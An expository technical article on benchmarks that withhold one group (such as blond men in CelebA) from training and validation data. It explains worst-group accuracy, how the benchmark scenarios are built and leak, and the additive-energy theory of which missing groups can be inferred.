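# Benchmarks that withhold a group from training: how they are built and what worst-group accuracy measures on them

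## Groups, spurious correlations and missing combinations

A compositional-shift benchmark tests a classifier on a combination of properties that is missing from its training data, although each property appears there separately. One such benchmark trains a classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The experimenters remove every blond man from the training data and from the validation data, the held-out examples they use to compare settings before the final test, but leave the test data unchanged. The classifier therefore learns from blond women, non-blond women and non-blond men, and is tested on blond men as well.

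Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) ran this test with ordinary training in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. The classifier got 96.0% of all test photographs right, averaged over three runs, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender was 27.7%. Their table does not name that combination, but it is probably blond men.

Each CelebA photograph has a label y, which the classifier has to predict (hair colour), and an attribute a, which is some other property (gender). A group is the set of all examples that share one combination (y, a), so CelebA has four groups. The withheld group is the one missing from training. Gender correlates strongly with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction, so it is a spurious attribute in this task. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues,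 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in CelebA's full training set are blond.

"Ordinary training" means empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n training examples, ERM picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attribute appears nowhere in this formula. Now take two rules that a classifier might learn. One answers "blond" whenever the hair is blond. The other answers "blond" whenever the hair is blond and the face is a woman's. On training data without blond men the two rules give the same answer for every photograph, so they have the same average loss, and ERM offers no ground for preferring the one that also works on men.

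Which rule the classifier learns then depends on what is easiest to learn. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem in which a "core" feature always agrees with the label and a spurious feature has a correlation of only 0.8 with it. They scale the spurious feature up fourfold, which makes a model learn it faster, and add 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model uses the spurious feature to classify the majority of each class and memorizes the exceptions by their noise, even though the core feature alone would have separated the classes almost perfectly. The example suggests that a model can fail to use a better feature that is available to it, but it doesn't establish that gender is easier to learn from a photograph than hair colour. The blond-men benchmark also differs from the example in that its training set has no exceptions to memorize.

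### The six datasets

Mahajan and colleagues built their benchmarks out of six existing datasets.

| Dataset | Input | Label y | Attribute a | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Photographs | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4 |
| CelebA | Photographs of faces | Blond or not blond | Female or male | 4 |
| MetaShift | Photographs | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 4 |
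| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word or none | 6 |
| CivilComments | Online comments | Toxic or not toxic | Which of eight identities the comment mentions | 16 |
| NICO++ | Photographs | One of 60 classes | Autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock or water | 360 |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land in the training data, and split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test data. They could set these proportions only because they made the images themselves. CelebA consists of existing photographs, and they used its "Blond_Hair" and "Male" annotations unchanged. The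 version of MetaShift used here also consists of existing photographs, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors.

In MultiNLI the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and the contradictory ones contain a negation word unusually often. Idrissi and colleagues found that the right answer is "contradiction" for 76.1% of the pairs whose second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A classifier can therefore do well on these pairs without comparing the sentences.

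CivilComments holds comments from online forums, annotated for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A comment can mention several identities, so the groups can overlap, unlike those in the image datasets. Idrissi and colleagues used a coarser version that records only whether any identity is mentioned. NICO++ crosses 60 classes with six settings, which gives 360 combinations. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed from training the combinations with fewer than 75 images, leaving 337, so the training set already had gaps before anyone set out to withhold a group.

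Only two of the six attributes are demographic. In CelebA, the attribute is the gender of the person in the picture. In CivilComments, it is an identity mentioned in the text, regardless of who wrote it, so a poor score concerns how a moderation system treats text about a group, and only indirectly the group's members. The other attributes are backgrounds, negation words and settings such as "rock" or "dim". A low score on waterbirds over land is evidence that a model relies on backgrounds and does not mean that it treats anyone unfairly.

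### Three accuracies

Let acc(g) be the share of test examples in group g that the classifier gets right, n(g) the number of test examples in that group, N the size of the whole test set and G the number of groups in it. Then:

- average accuracy = Σ n(g) · acc(g) / N
- group-balanced accuracy = Σ acc(g) / G
- worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups

An invented test set of 1,000 photographs shows how far apart the three can lie.

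| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Men, not blond | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Women, blond | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| Men, blond | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The classifier gets 966 photographs right, so its average accuracy is 96.6%. Its group-balanced accuracy is (98 + 99 + 90 + 30) / 4 = 79.25%, and its worst-group accuracy is 30%. The average would rise to only 97.3% if the classifier got every blond man right, and fall to only 96.3% if it got them all wrong. Worst-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, since classifying one more blond man correctly raises it by ten points.

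The names of these measures, and sometimes their definitions, vary between papers. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for the group-balanced figure and "balanced accuracy" for the mean over classes. On the invented table, the mean over classes is about 92% (98.5% for people who are not blond, 86% for blond people), because blond women far outnumber blond men and so largely determine the accuracy for their class. A reader who mistook this for the group-balanced figure would overestimate that figure by 13 points.

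Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Mahajan and colleagues weight each group by its share of the test data. For Waterbirds, where the test data are more evenly split among the groups than the training data, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. This is sensible when every group occurs in training, but it would give a withheld group a weight of zero.

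### Rare, missing and never seen

Training data can fall short on blond men to different degrees, and the degree determines which remedies are available.

A group may be rare in the training set, and rarity alone can greatly reduce accuracy on it. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's original training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM until it classified at least 99.9% of every group's training photographs correctly, but its accuracy on the worst group in the test was only 41.1%. When the training set has at least some examples of a group, the experimenter can give them more weight. One standard correction divides each example's loss by the frequency of its group, which multiplies the loss for each blond man by about 117.

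A combination may also be absent from the training data even though both of its values occur. For example, the data may include both blond people and men, but no blond men. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that reweighting fails in this case, because it would mean dividing by a group frequency of zero and there are no photographs whose loss could be scaled up. To classify blond men correctly, the classifier has to combine what it learns from blond women and from men with other hair.

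Finally, an attribute value may be missing from the training data, as it would be if the data contained no men. A classifier that had learned to rely on hair might still work on photographs of men, but the training data would not show how photographs of men and women differ, so no method could use the gender annotations to separate gender from hair colour.

Compositional shift is the middle case, in which the combination is new and its parts are not. Mahajan and colleagues define it with two conditions. Write z = (y, a) for a combination, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Each distribution splits into how often a combination occurs and what its examples look like: p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x|z), and likewise for q. Let Z(train) and Z(test) be the sets of combinations that occur in training and in the test, and let Z(×) be the set of all combinations that one can form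 from values seen in training. Then:

1. p(x|z) = q(x|z) for every z in Z(×);
2. Z(test) is not contained in Z(train), but it is contained in Z(×).

In the CelebA example, Z(train) has three members. Training includes both hair labels and both genders, so Z(×) has all four combinations, including every one in the test. If the experimenters had removed every man from training, "female" would be the only gender seen there, Z(×) would have only two members, and a test that included men would violate the second condition.

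Anyone can check the second condition by counting annotations. The first is an assumption that blond men in the test photographs look like those who would have been in the training data. No one can check this from the training data, because they contain no blond men. If experimenters create the gap by deleting examples from an existing dataset, the assumption is about as safe as the dataset's original division into training and test data. It would be much less safe if, say, the training photographs came from studios and the test photographs of blond men came from street cameras.

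### Where the idea came from

These benchmarks combine two lines of research. One is about recognizing new combinations of familiar things. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes work by Atzmon and colleagues on images of unseen attribute–object combinations. They treated the image as jointly caused by its attribute and object. They assumed that p(x|a, o), the distribution of images given both, stays the same between training and test, while the distribution given only one of them may change. This assumption is an earlier form of the first condition of compositional shift.

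The other line of work concerns worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, and the groupings of CelebA and MultiNLI that later work adopted, to study group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Group DRO minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses, rather than the overall average loss that ERM minimizes. With training limited to a single pass over the data, it reached 88.3% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 25.0% for ERM. However, every group was present in training, and group DRO requires this because it takes the maximum over the groups in the training data. Idrissi and colleagues found that evening out the group sizes worked nearly as well on most of these datasets, but their comparisons also assume that every group is present in training.

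In 2023 several papers moved past it, but they did not agree on a name for the new problem. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets in SubpopBench and sorted the shifts in those datasets into four types. One type, "attribute generalization", covers attributes with no training examples. Their formula sets the probability of the attribute given the label to zero, which fits both an attribute missing from one class and an attribute missing from all of them. They include datasets of both kinds. In ImageNetBG, the test backgrounds are new. In NICO++, 23 combinations of class and setting are missing, but every setting still appears in training because each has 60 combinations.

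To study missing combinations on their own, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained classifiers to name the shape of a coloured object held by a robotic arm in photographs. Training included every shape and every colour but only some of the pairings, such as red cubes and blue spheres, while the test added others, such as blue cubes. They called success on the missing pairings "systematic generalization". They assumed, much as Mahajan and colleagues did, that images of a given combination look alike in training and test, and that the test covers all combinations of the observed values equally. They also noted that many methods for group robustness tacitly require every group to be present in training.

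Tsirigotis and colleagues use "systematic" differently from *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023), the paper from which Mahajan and colleagues took the term "compositional shift". In *Causal Triplet*, a model sees one image from before an action and one from after it, and must name the action. Under compositional shift, training and test have the same object classes but no action-object pairings in common. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, gives an example: the model must recognize the opening of a drawer after training on the opening of a door and the closing of a drawer. Under what *Causal Triplet* calls "systematic shift", the test object classes are new, which Tsirigotis and colleagues' "systematic" excludes.

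Liu and colleagues' baseline scored 96% on familiar pairings of action and object, 36% on new pairings, and 48% on wholly new objects. The results vary too much between runs to rank the two shifts, but they don't suggest that a missing combination is the milder problem. A follow-up check suggests that the model did poorly on new pairings because it had tied actions to the objects that usually went with them. When Liu and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify the object from the model's internal representation of the action, it succeeded about 87% of the time.

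Mahajan and colleagues use the same name with a looser definition. In *Causal Triplet*, every pairing in the compositional test is new, so overall accuracy on that test measures accuracy on unseen combinations. The test sets in Mahajan and colleagues' benchmarks mix the withheld group with groups the classifier has seen, so they report worst-group accuracy beside the average. They also applied the idea to datasets that researchers already used to compare methods such as group DRO. Except for NICO++, the standard versions of those datasets have every group in both training and test data, so they can't be used to test whether a classifier copes with a combination it has never seen.

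## Removing one group at a time from training and validation data

An experimenter can turn such a dataset into a test of unseen combinations by deleting examples from it. Mahajan and colleagues did this one group at a time. Spelled out as steps, the procedure is:

1. Label every example with its group, (y, a).
2. Count the examples of each group in the training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose one group z and delete all of its examples from the training set and the validation set.
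4. Leave the test set unchanged, so that it still contains z.
5. Train every method on the reduced training set, choose its settings on the reduced validation set, and measure its accuracy on the full test set. Repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
6. Restore z and return to step 3 with the next group, until every group has had its turn.

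Each pass through steps 3 to 5 is one scenario. The whole benchmark is then a set of triples,

(D(train) without z, D(val) without z, D(test)), one for each z in Z(×),

where D(train), D(val) and D(test) are the three parts of the original dataset. The test set is the same in every triple, so two scenarios can't differ in score because one had easier test examples. Deleting one group at a time also keeps the task well defined, since the loss of several groups at once can leave combinations that no method could infer from the rest.

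There are as many scenarios as groups, and this makes the procedure expensive:

training runs = scenarios × methods × runs per method and scenario.

Mahajan and colleagues compared eight methods. For each, they drew five random sets of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and reported means over three seeds. They do not say whether they ran all five sets with all three seeds. The table gives the amount of training required in either case, and the amount that would be required with the larger searches that Yang and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues ran on the datasets with no group removed.

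| Search for each method and scenario | Runs | 8 methods, 4 groups | 8 methods, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 draws, the best one repeated with two more seeds | 7 | 224 | 896 |
| 5 draws, each with three seeds | 15 | 480 | 1,920 |
| 16 draws, the best one rerun with three seeds (Yang and colleagues) | 19 | 608 | 2,432 |
| 50 draws, each run five times (Idrissi and colleagues) | 250 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

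This count excludes the comparison runs with no group deleted. Mahajan and colleagues also built a version of CelebA with three more attributes (eyeglasses, hats and earrings), which has 32 groups and so 32 scenarios. They may have used only five draws because the number of scenarios multiplies the number of runs.

### What each deletion leaves

A dataset's scenarios can differ greatly because its groups vary so much in size. In the two tables below, the last column gives the training accuracy of the best rule that uses only the attribute, not the bird or the hair.

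**Waterbirds**

| Withheld group | Images deleted | Images left | Waterbirds among them | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,795 | 23.2% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,297 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4,611 | 24.1% | 98.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3,738 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 4,739 | 22.3% | 96.1% |

**CelebA**

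| Withheld group | Images deleted | Images left | Blond people among them | Accuracy from gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 162,770 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 91,141 | 26.6% | 98.5% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 95,896 | 25.3% | 76.1% |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 139,890 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 161,383 | 14.2% | 85.8% |

The group counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, with the Waterbirds group names corrected. Their table labels the 56 images in the smallest group as landbirds on water and swaps the other group names to match. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land.

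Withholding waterbirds on land removes only 56 images and barely changes the training set, but withholding landbirds on land removes 73% of it and leaves mostly waterbirds. The background then stops being useful, because most of the remaining birds are waterbirds on either background, and always predicting "waterbird" would be correct for 85.8% of them.

By contrast, removing the non-blond women from CelebA creates a far stronger spurious correlation than the original dataset had. In the original data, gender alone doesn't help predict hair colour, because most women and most men are not blond, so the best guess for everyone is "not blond". After the removal, every remaining woman is blond and 98% of the men are not, so gender alone gives the right answer for 98.5% of the photographs. When the blond women are removed instead, the figure in the last column is 99.0% simply because hardly anyone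 left is blond.

Low scores in different scenarios may therefore have different causes, apart from the effect of having less data. Group sizes are uneven in the other datasets too. By Yang and colleagues' counts, the largest and smallest groups have 789 and 196 of the 2,276 training images in MetaShift, 67,376 and 1,521 of the 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, and 31,282 and 1,003 of the 148,304 entries in CivilComments.

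Deleting a group also changes how often a model trains on each remaining example. Mahajan and colleagues fixed the length of training for each dataset, and for Waterbirds they report 5,000 epochs, or passes over the data. They probably mean 5,000 steps, each on one small batch of images, because Yang and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on this dataset. With batches of 64, a model would then process 320,000 images, or 67 passes over the full training set but 247 passes over the 1,297 images that remain after landbirds on land are removed.

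### Two complications in CivilComments

The groups in CivilComments overlap, and Mahajan and colleagues do not explain what happens to a comment that mentions both women and Muslims when one of its groups is withheld. Most likely, the training set includes each comment once for every identity it mentions. According to Idrissi and colleagues, 108,121 training comments mention at least one of the eight identities. The training set that Yang and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues used has 148,304 entries, even though each of its 16 groups requires one of those identities, so each comment would appear about 1.4 times on average. Someone could confirm this inference by looking for repeated texts in the processed files.

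The second complication is that Mahajan and colleagues' appendix codes toxic comments as y = 0 and non-toxic comments as y = 1, the reverse of the usual coding. According to TensorFlow's description of the original data, toxicity is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. Analysis code from the Community Data Science Collective counts a comment as toxic when this fraction is 0.5 or more, so toxic comments would naturally be coded as 1.

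Mahajan and colleagues' results fit the usual coding better, with y = 0 for non-toxic comments. By Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 83.6% of the training comments that mention an identity are not toxic. A classifier trained with part of one class missing will tend to predict that class less often, so average accuracy should fall if the missing part came from the larger class, and hold steady or rise if it came from the smaller one. ERM's average accuracy was 80.3% with nothing deleted, a mean of 78.9% across the eight scenarios that withhold a group with y = 0, and a mean of 81.9% across the eight that withhold a group with y = 1. So y = 0 behaves like the larger, non-toxic class, and the appendix probably has the two codes reversed.

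The mix-up doesn't change the accuracies, but it reverses their meaning, and a moderation team would respond to the two meanings in opposite ways. In the scenario that withholds (0, 4), ERM's worst-group accuracy was 38.0%. If the attribute codes follow the order in which the appendix lists the identities, 4 stands for Muslims. On the appendix's reading, the classifier was trained without toxic comments that mention Muslims, so it might let abuse through. On the more likely reading, it was trained without harmless comments that mention Muslims, so it might flag ordinary comments because they mention Muslims.

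### Why the validation set has to lose the group too

Leaving the withheld group in the validation set can leak information about that group into the final model, even though the model isn't trained directly on that set. Experimenters use the validation set to choose hyperparameters and often to decide when to stop training, and the withheld group can influence each of these choices.

Suppose that blond men are missing from training and that an experimenter has to choose between two settings. These numbers are invented.

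| | Each of the three remaining groups | Blond men | Mean of three groups | Mean of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 95% | 60% | 95% | 86.25% |
| Setting B | 96% | 20% | 96% | 77% |

Model B would be chosen using a validation set without blond men, and model A using one that includes them. The chosen model's worst-group accuracy in the final test would be about 20% in the first case and 60% in the second, although neither model trained on any blond men. The higher figure measures how well a method does when someone has labelled examples of the missing combination but uses them only to choose between models, not how well it does without such examples.

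When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method, averaged over four datasets. Every group was present in both training and validation, so the experiment measures how much selection matters in general, not the effect of keeping a withheld group in the validation data. In their artificial problem, a model trained with reweighted groups did well on the worst group only if they stopped training at the right time.

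Some methods also fit part of the model to the validation set. Deep feature reweighting, which Yang and colleagues tested, trains a network by ERM and then retrains its last layer on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. If the withheld group were still in the validation set, this method would train the last layer on it.

NICO++ gives a rough measure of how much removing groups from the validation set matters, because it is the only dataset in which nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues reserved 25 images of each combination of class and setting for validation and 50 for the test, and trained on the rest. This left no training images for 23 combinations, which still appeared in the validation set. Mahajan and colleagues kept the training set as it was and dropped these 23 groups from the validation set, so both sets contained the same groups. NICO++ therefore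 has a single scenario, in which all 23 groups are missing at once.

Removing the 23 groups from the validation set barely changed the scores. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.3% both before and after, with the same standard error, which suggests that the selection rule picked the same models. Compositional risk minimization (CRM), Mahajan and colleagues' method, went from 39.0% to 40.3%, a difference well within its standard errors of 3.2 and 4.3 points. The largest change among the eight methods was group DRO's, which rose from 33.7% to 36.7%. If group DRO had benefited from having those groups in the validation set, its score should have fallen when they were removed.

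This is weak evidence about the other datasets, because the 23 groups had little influence on selection. If each of the 337 other groups has its full 25 validation images, they account for 8,425 of the 8,726 images, which leaves about 300 for the 23 groups. Mahajan and colleagues' selection rule weights every group equally, so the 23 groups made up 6.4% of the score. In Waterbirds or CelebA, a withheld group that stayed in the validation set would make up 25% of the score. Under a rule that selects by the worst group, that group alone could determine the selection.

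### Choosing settings from the groups that remain

After deleting a group, Mahajan and colleagues chose hyperparameters by group-balanced accuracy on the validation set. In a four-group dataset, this is the mean of the accuracies on the three remaining groups. They did this for all eight methods, so even ERM, which ignores attributes in training, depended on attributes for its hyperparameters.

Equal weights have a practical advantage in Waterbirds because group-balanced accuracy does not depend on group proportions. According to the instructions that come with the *group DRO* code, the Waterbirds validation and test sets have different group proportions from the training set. Selecting models by average validation accuracy would tune them to the validation set's proportions.

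The search was coarse. For the image datasets, Mahajan and colleagues drew the learning rate from between 0.00001 and 0.001, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from between 0.000001 and 0.001, and the batch size from between 32 and 128. If a fifth of this space gives good results for some method, five random draws have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one good setting, and 16 draws, the number Yang and colleagues used, have a 97% chance. A method can therefore look worse than another in one scenario because its draws were unlucky, and rerunning a poor setting with three seeds does not correct for this.

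More fundamentally, experimenters cannot use any rule of this kind to determine whether a model will classify the missing group accurately. When the training and validation data contain no blond men, a classifier that recognizes blond hair only on women scores the same as one that recognizes it on anyone, whether they select by group-balanced accuracy or by accuracy on the worst remaining group.

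Yang and colleagues studied selecting models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires no attribute labels. They compared this with oracle selection, which uses the test data to choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Averaged over their 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points below the oracle's when models were selected by worst-class accuracy, and 10.2 points below when they were selected by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

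These figures are encouraging for anyone who lacks attribute labels, but they do not apply to a validation set with a group removed. In Yang and colleagues' CelebA experiment, the validation set still included blond men, even if they were not labeled as men, so a model that failed on them lost some accuracy on the blond class. Once blond men are removed, accuracy on the blond class is accuracy on blond women, and the criterion no longer reflects the model's failure on blond men.

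Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tried to find a better selection criterion in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a study of how more than 5,000 image models handle unseen combinations of properties such as shape, size and colour. They normally selected models by accuracy on a random 10% of the training data, which contains only familiar combinations. They also tried metrics designed to improve performance on unseen combinations, but these did no better. Their datasets and way of withholding combinations differ from Mahajan and colleagues', so the result does not rule out a better metric for CelebA, but it suggests that one is not easy to find.

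Tsirigotis and colleagues likewise drew their validation data only from the pairings of shape and colour that occur in training. To do without attribute labels in validation as well, they trained a separate network and used its predictions in place of the attribute to select models. Even with this method, validation cannot measure accuracy on the missing pairings.

Another way to choose settings is to hide a second group from training, keep it in the validation set, and select the settings that do best on it. This is feasible with 337 groups but not with four. In CelebA, if blond men are already withheld, hiding the blond women as well would leave no blond people in training, and hiding the non-blond men would leave no men. Hiding the non-blond women would leave only blond women and non-blond men, so hair colour and gender would coincide perfectly. In the small benchmarks, an experimenter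 therefore has to choose settings without knowing how they affect accuracy on the withheld group. Someone who deploys a classifier without knowing which combinations will appear is in the same position, which is a good reason to build the benchmark this way.

### What deletion does not remove

Deleting a group removes the examples labeled with a particular pair of annotations. The model may still learn about that combination from data outside the training set, or from training examples that have the combination but aren't annotated with it.

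Pretraining is the most obvious way a model could still see examples of the removed group. Mahajan and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, a standard language model, both already trained on other data, and then adjusted all the weights. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments with the same two networks, the earlier data were ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and a corpus of books and English Wikipedia. Collections this broad may well contain blond men or waterbirds on land, and deleting those groups from the benchmark's training and validation data does not remove them from the pretraining data.

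There is some evidence that the choice of pretraining data matters. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual version of ImageNet with a larger one, and then with SWAG, a still larger collection, and found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy at each step. The larger collections may cover more of the rare combinations, or they may simply produce better features, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Their treatment of Living17 also suggests that pretraining data matters. They trained on it from scratch, although they used a pretrained network for all the other image datasets. This is presumably because Living17 consists of ImageNet images and its test set contains subclasses that are absent from training, so a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have had labelled examples of those subclasses.

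The leak in CelebA or Waterbirds would be milder than that, since a network does not learn this task's labels for blond men from ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining was also not enough to solve the problem, since ERM still did badly on CelebA's worst group when blond men were missing. But it makes a high score harder to interpret, because the method may have recombined what it learned from the three remaining groups or made good use of features the network already had. Tsirigotis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by pretraining their network on the training set's own images, without labels. If this is done after the group is deleted, the network has not seen the missing combination in some other collection.

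Annotation errors are a second way for examples from the withheld group to reach the model. A blond man whom an annotator marked as a woman, or as not blond, stays in the training data when the blond men are removed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may contain mistakes in both labels and attributes, but they did not examine the effect. Even a low error rate could matter because the groups differ so much in size. If 0.5% of the 22,880 photographs annotated as blond women showed men, about 114 blond men would remain, correctly labelled as blond. The true rate may be higher or lower, and estimating it would require inspecting a sample of the photographs.

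In the text datasets, removing a group can leave examples that closely resemble it, even when the annotators make no mistakes, because of how the groups are defined. MultiNLI's list of negation words has only four entries, which Idrissi and colleagues kept so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. A sentence negated with "not" counts as having no negation, so removing the contradictions with a negation word leaves those with "not" in the data. In CivilComments, toxicity is a matter of degree. With a cut-off of 0.5, a comment that 45% of its annotators called toxic counts as non-toxic, so it remains after the toxic comments about the same identity are removed.

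Finally, duplicates can leak withheld examples into the training data if the copies have different annotations. Exact copies with the same annotations do no harm, because the deletion removes them all. CivilComments probably has thousands of copies whose annotations differ. If comments do appear once for each identity they mention, withholding the toxic comments about Muslims removes only the entries filed under "Muslim". A toxic comment that mentions both Muslims and women would still be in the training set under "female", with the same text and label.

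Even with these copies, the benchmark is not trivial. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 61.0% with no group deleted, and it fell to between 36% and 40% in four of the 16 scenarios. But the scenarios would probably be harder if every text in the withheld group were gone. An experimenter could fix this by finding every comment that belongs to the withheld group and removing all of its copies, whichever identity they are filed under. This would also remove some examples from other groups, so the experimenter would have to recount the groups.

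In the image datasets, the copies to look for are near-identical photographs with different annotations, such as two shots of the same man with only one of them marked blond. An experimenter can search for them by comparing each deleted image with the remaining ones and inspecting the closest matches by eye. This would take an afternoon for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land.

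## Which withheld groups can be inferred from the rest

Withholding a group from training may create a test that no method could pass. Without blond men, the training photographs fit more than one rule for blond hair, so inferring anything about the missing group requires an assumption about how hair colour and gender together affect a photograph. Given such an assumption, a benchmark designer can tell from a list of the remaining groups whether they determine the missing one.

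### One energy term per attribute

Mahajan and colleagues assume that the examples of each group (y, a) follow an additive energy distribution:

p(x|y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a).

An energy is a score that is low when an input fits well. In CelebA, E₁ measures how badly photograph x fits hair colour y, and E₂ how badly it fits gender a. Z(y, a) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Another assumption is that every possible x has some probability, however small, in every group.

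Under this assumption, each term can be any function of the whole image, even one as complicated as a deep network, and both terms can depend on the same pixels. The image itself doesn't have to be the sum of a "hair" part and a "gender" part, a requirement in some earlier theories of how models handle new combinations.

What the assumption rules out is a third term, E₃(x, y, a), that depends on the pair. Taking logarithms and subtracting shows what this means:

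log p(x|blond, man) − log p(x|blond, woman) = E₂(x, woman) − E₂(x, man) + constant.

Hair colour affects only the constant, so a beard or a short haircut must be equally strong evidence for "man" whether the hair is blond or not. Men can differ from women in any way, as long as the difference doesn't change with hair colour. The assumption would fail if blond men wore their hair longer than other men, while blond women wore theirs at the same length as other women.

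### Adding and subtracting groups

If each attribute contributes its own term, the energy of a missing group can be a sum of energies from groups in training. To find the right sum, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each attribute value. This is a one-hot encoding, and they write it σ(z). For Waterbirds without waterbirds on land, the sum is:

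| Group | Weight | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Waterbird on land** | sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between landbirds on land and landbirds on water is the change from water to land, and adding that change to waterbirds on water gives waterbirds on land.

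The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of all groups that such sums can reach. A group z′ belongs to it if there are weights α(z), adding up to one, such that

σ(z′) = Σ α(z) · σ(z), summed over the training groups z.

Waterbirds on land can't be inferred without a negative weight. With only positive weights, including any landbird group would leave a positive value in the landbird column, and the only other group, waterbirds on water, has no land in its encoding. The hull is called "discrete" because a sum counts only if it encodes an actual group, so a sum with 1/2 in the landbird column does not count.

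For the probabilities, adding energies means multiplying and subtracting them means dividing:

p(x|waterbird, land) ∝ p(x|landbird, land) · p(x|waterbird, water) / p(x|landbird, water).

This is different from mixing photographs of the three groups, which would never produce a waterbird on land.

Mahajan and colleagues give an example with points in a plane. Two attributes each take the value −1 or +1, and the points of group (z₁, z₂) follow a normal distribution centred on (z₁, z₂) with variance 1 in each direction. Training omits the group at (−1, −1). Multiplying the densities of (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) and dividing by that of (+1, +1) gives a result proportional to exp(−½[(x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ + 1)²]). This is a normal distribution centred on (−1, −1), the same distribution as that of the missing group.

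The best possible classifier for the three training groups still gets this group wrong. If the three are equally common, it gives z₁ = +1 a probability of 53% at the point (−1, −1). The groups (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are equally close to that point, so the more distant (+1, +1) raises the probability above 50%. The training data can therefore contain enough information to infer a missing group even though a classifier fitted perfectly to them does not use it.

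### Theorem 1

Mahajan and colleagues' first theorem covers any group in the hull. Suppose that the true distribution and the learned one both have additive energies, and that the two agree exactly on every training group. Then they also agree on every group in the discrete affine hull. The proof has three steps:

1. For a training group z, equal probabilities mean equal logarithms. The learned total energy therefore equals the true one plus a number C(z) that doesn't depend on x.
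2. The energy of a group z′ in the hull is the weighted sum of the training groups' energies, with the same weights α(z) as in its encoding. This holds for both the true and the learned energies, so for z′ they differ by Σ α(z) · C(z), which again doesn't depend on x.
3. Adding a number to the energy multiplies the probability of every x by the same factor. Probabilities must add up to one, so Z(z′) cancels that factor and the two distributions are identical.

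Bayes' rule gives a classifier if the distribution of every group is known and the frequency of each group in the test set is known or assumed. CRM, a method by Mahajan and colleagues, reaches the same result without modelling the images themselves.

The theorem requires a perfect match for every x, including photographs that look like waterbirds on land, which almost never occur in the three training groups. In two dimensions, the groups overlap enough that a large sample is sufficient. With real images, the groups hardly overlap, so the result depends heavily on how the network extends its energy terms to unfamiliar inputs.

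MultiNLI is an extreme case because four words define its attribute, negation. A pair whose second sentence contains "never" has probability zero in every group without negation, which violates the assumption that every x has nonzero probability in every group. The formula for a missing negation group would divide zero by zero, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for that group.

### Finding the hull on a grid

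For two attributes, a designer can find the hull without solving equations. The designer draws a table with a row for each label and a column for each attribute value, marks the training groups, and links any two marked cells that share a row or a column. Cells that are linked directly or through other cells form a component. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the hull consists of every cell whose row and column both contain cells from the same component.

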